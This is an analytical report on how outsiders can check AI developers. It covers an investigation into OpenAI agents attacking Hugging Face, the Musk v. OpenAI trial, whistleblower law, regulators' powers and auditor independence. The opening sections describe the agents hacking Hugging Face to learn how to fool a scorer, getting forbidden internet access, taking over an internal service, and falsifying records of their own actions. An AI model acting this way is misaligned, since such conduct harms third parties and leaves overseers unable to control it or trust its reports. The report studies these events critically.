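The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, people had assumed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

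The two reports differ most on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test questions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it into accepting answers they had got by cheating.

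Both explanations may be partly right, because the agents were looking for test material on Hugging Face before the main attack began. Deceiving an examiner is more worrying than looking up an answer, so OpenAI had some reason to prefer the milder explanation, though it did not hide that the agents were cheating. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so they were not replying to it.

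OpenAI's report is more useful on what the company knew before the attack, which the investigators had no mandate to examine.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test; those on call advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
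| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert led to a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

These dates reflect badly on OpenAI, so they deserve a good deal of trust. They also support the two employees' emailed warnings about poor monitoring. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

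OpenAI writes that before the attack the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This covers leaders but not their staff, who by OpenAI's own account had identified the board on 27 June. The sentence may be true, but it describes a failure to pass on a warning rather than a lack of warnings.

OpenAI's report also has gaps. Forlini points out that it omits the exact instructions the agents received, as well as the code and sample messages that would let other experts check its account. The investigators did describe the instructions, which told agents to use only one approved method and warned that they would fail if they used another.

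Hugging Face's account is a useful check because it comes from logs that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, the same day that OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier blog post (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators all say the intrusion ended on 13 July.

### What the investigators could not check

After 13 July the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The scope excluded these later break-ins, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for fixing them, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

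Even within the scope, three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt, quoted in Axios' *AI+* (2026), half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The model made mistakes they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

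Critics objected more to the inquiry's terms than to its findings. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison seems unfair for the week the investigators studied, because they recovered a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity from that week, but it is more accurate for everything outside it.

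David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this, writing that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this concern influenced judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's later dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, may make other employees less forthcoming with future investigators.

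The German wiki episode, which came to light less than two weeks after the two reports, shows how much a narrow scope can leave out. According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees, but as Nolan reports it, that denial does not contradict the claim about executives. OpenAI also did not say when it had learned of the episode, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew while the investigators were on site.

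METR has asked for broader access in future inquiries, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. Companies may reply that this would expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who used to work at OpenAI, answers that nuclear and aviation companies also guard their designs and still let outsiders examine them, according to the institute.

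### What Musk v. OpenAI put on record

In a lawsuit, the company no longer decides alone what to hand over. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that Altman and others had broken a promise to run it as a nonprofit. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

The Musk v. Altman trial made public several documents that reporters might otherwise have got only from a leak. One was a 2017 email to Musk from OpenAI executives, who feared he "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. The trial also confirmed earlier reports that OpenAI had discussed a merger with Anthropic after the board fired Altman in 2023.

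Mira Murati's September 2022 memo to Altman is especially good evidence because she wrote it 14 months before the firing, when she had no dismissal to justify or lawsuit to influence. According to a Reuters account carried by The Standard, she told him that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing chaos. This supports the complaints about how he managed people, but it isn't an accusation of lying.

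The accusations of dishonesty came mainly from testimony. While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. The eight were not all independent sources, because Ilya Sutskever had taken much of his material from Murati, and the former directors had read his memos. Some of the testimony was secondhand. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, told the court that the board had heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman calling employees to describe the firing as an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

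Altman testified that he was honest, and other witnesses supported him. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that Altman had been honest in all of their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said that Altman had been forthright about his investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Both accounts and those of the critics could be true, since a person can be honest with some colleagues and not with others. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return, so he could not say from experience how Altman had treated the previous board.

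OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that most of the staff had signed a letter asking for Altman's reinstatement. The letter is weak evidence that he was honest, because employees had their jobs and equity to protect.

Musk's own credibility suffered too. OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Altman testified that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Murati, whose evidence damaged Altman most, also remembered Musk "creating chaos" among executives, Bloomberg Government reported. Musk conceded part of OpenAI's case by testifying that he had supported a for-profit entity, though he said he objected to what Altman and Brockman did with it (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)).

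Musk lost the case because he sued too late, not because of any of this. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took about two hours to reach that finding on 18 May. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. OpenAI could win on the deadline even if no juror believed Altman, although Musk's lawyer had told the jury otherwise. The verdict is therefore almost no evidence about who told the truth. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal would probably also be about the deadline.

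The sworn statements and documents are useful but limited as a record of safety practice. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no single decisive document in the first two weeks of the trial. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the judge told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The main exception was Murati's testimony that Altman had misinformed her about a safety review.

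California and Florida have sued OpenAI over safety, so their lawsuits could make test records public. But the cases could take years, and a settlement could keep most of the evidence private. In US lawsuits, companies can usually give documents to their opponents under an order that keeps the documents confidential unless a lawyer uses them in court.

### Reporting to an authority

Employees can report to an authority without waiting for a lawsuit or the company's permission. California's SB 53, which bans false safety statements, also protects some employees who do this. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the law. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by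 clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who sees an alarming message may have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. The protections apply only to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can deal with the problem. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside safety organisation.

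The public will learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within three months (six in some cases). The Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted website since November 2025. However, most OpenAI and Anthropic employees work in the United States, and it is unclear how much the directive could help someone there.

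Evidence from other industries suggests that employees are a valuable source. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
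| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than the auditors or the securities regulator, whose job it was to look for them. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that, as a result, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The study could include only frauds that someone exposed, so it does not show how many employees noticed a fraud and kept quiet.

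Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of what it recovers, employees brought 41% of the cases to light, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. SB 53 offers no reward, only legal fees for an employee who sues successfully. An employee who reported that a developer had misled its investors could receive a reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

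Reports that never leave the company can be useful too. Using data from a large provider of corporate hotlines, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In an early version of the study, based on more than 1.2 million reports, companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

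This is a correlation, and staff may report more at companies where managers already listen, which may get sued less anyway. Still, it is a reason not to treat many internal complaints at an AI developer as a sign of bad management. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally brief directors and officers every quarter. If a company published how many reports it received and how many led to a change, outsiders could learn something without seeing the reports themselves.

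### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of inspection over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those from US companies that sell in the EU. Under Article 91 it can demand documents. Article 92 lets the Office test a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office is investigating an EU-wide risk. It can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

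Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the regulator may be able to use these powers to settle a dispute for itself but not for anyone else. In the wiki episode, for example, Nolan reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when it arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI was on time. Nolan attributes a 15-day deadline, and a two-day deadline for the worst incidents, to Article 55 of the Act, but that article requires only a report "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

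The Act may also miss some of the models that outsiders know least about. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release. The AI Office could more easily ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

US authorities have less access. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. A letter from individual members has no legal force, unlike a committee's subpoena. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not have covered these events. SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Another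 provision covers models that deceive their developer, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. The office will depend mostly on what developers send it, so the law is closer to compulsory disclosure than to inspection.

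### Auditors that the companies hire

Six companies have agreed to let in outside auditors, though no law requires it. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters. The promise comes from a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September, so a company that misses the deadline would not necessarily be breaking the law.

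Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring. An auditor who starts before then will have to assess the company against its own rules or wait for the standards.

An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract also has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

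Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and their plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Auditing an AI developer is also harder than measuring pollution, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a safety test was good enough.

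Invented figures show what such a change could be worth to outsiders. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer cut its tests short, and that auditors always pass a developer that did not. If they also pass 70% of those that did, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 23%:

new odds = (3/7) × 0.7 = 0.3, a probability of about 23%.

If independence cut false passes by 80%, to 14%, the same clean audit would lower it to about 6%:

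new odds = (3/7) × 0.14 = 0.06.

Outsiders can use an audit only if they learn what it found. A listed company's financial auditor publishes a signed opinion, and investors know which standards it refers to. An AI developer's contract could instead limit the auditor to a private briefing for the board, as seems to have happened with WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. Without revealing sensitive details, an auditor could still publish the scope of the work, the records the company refused to show, and whether the required tests were complete by the release date.
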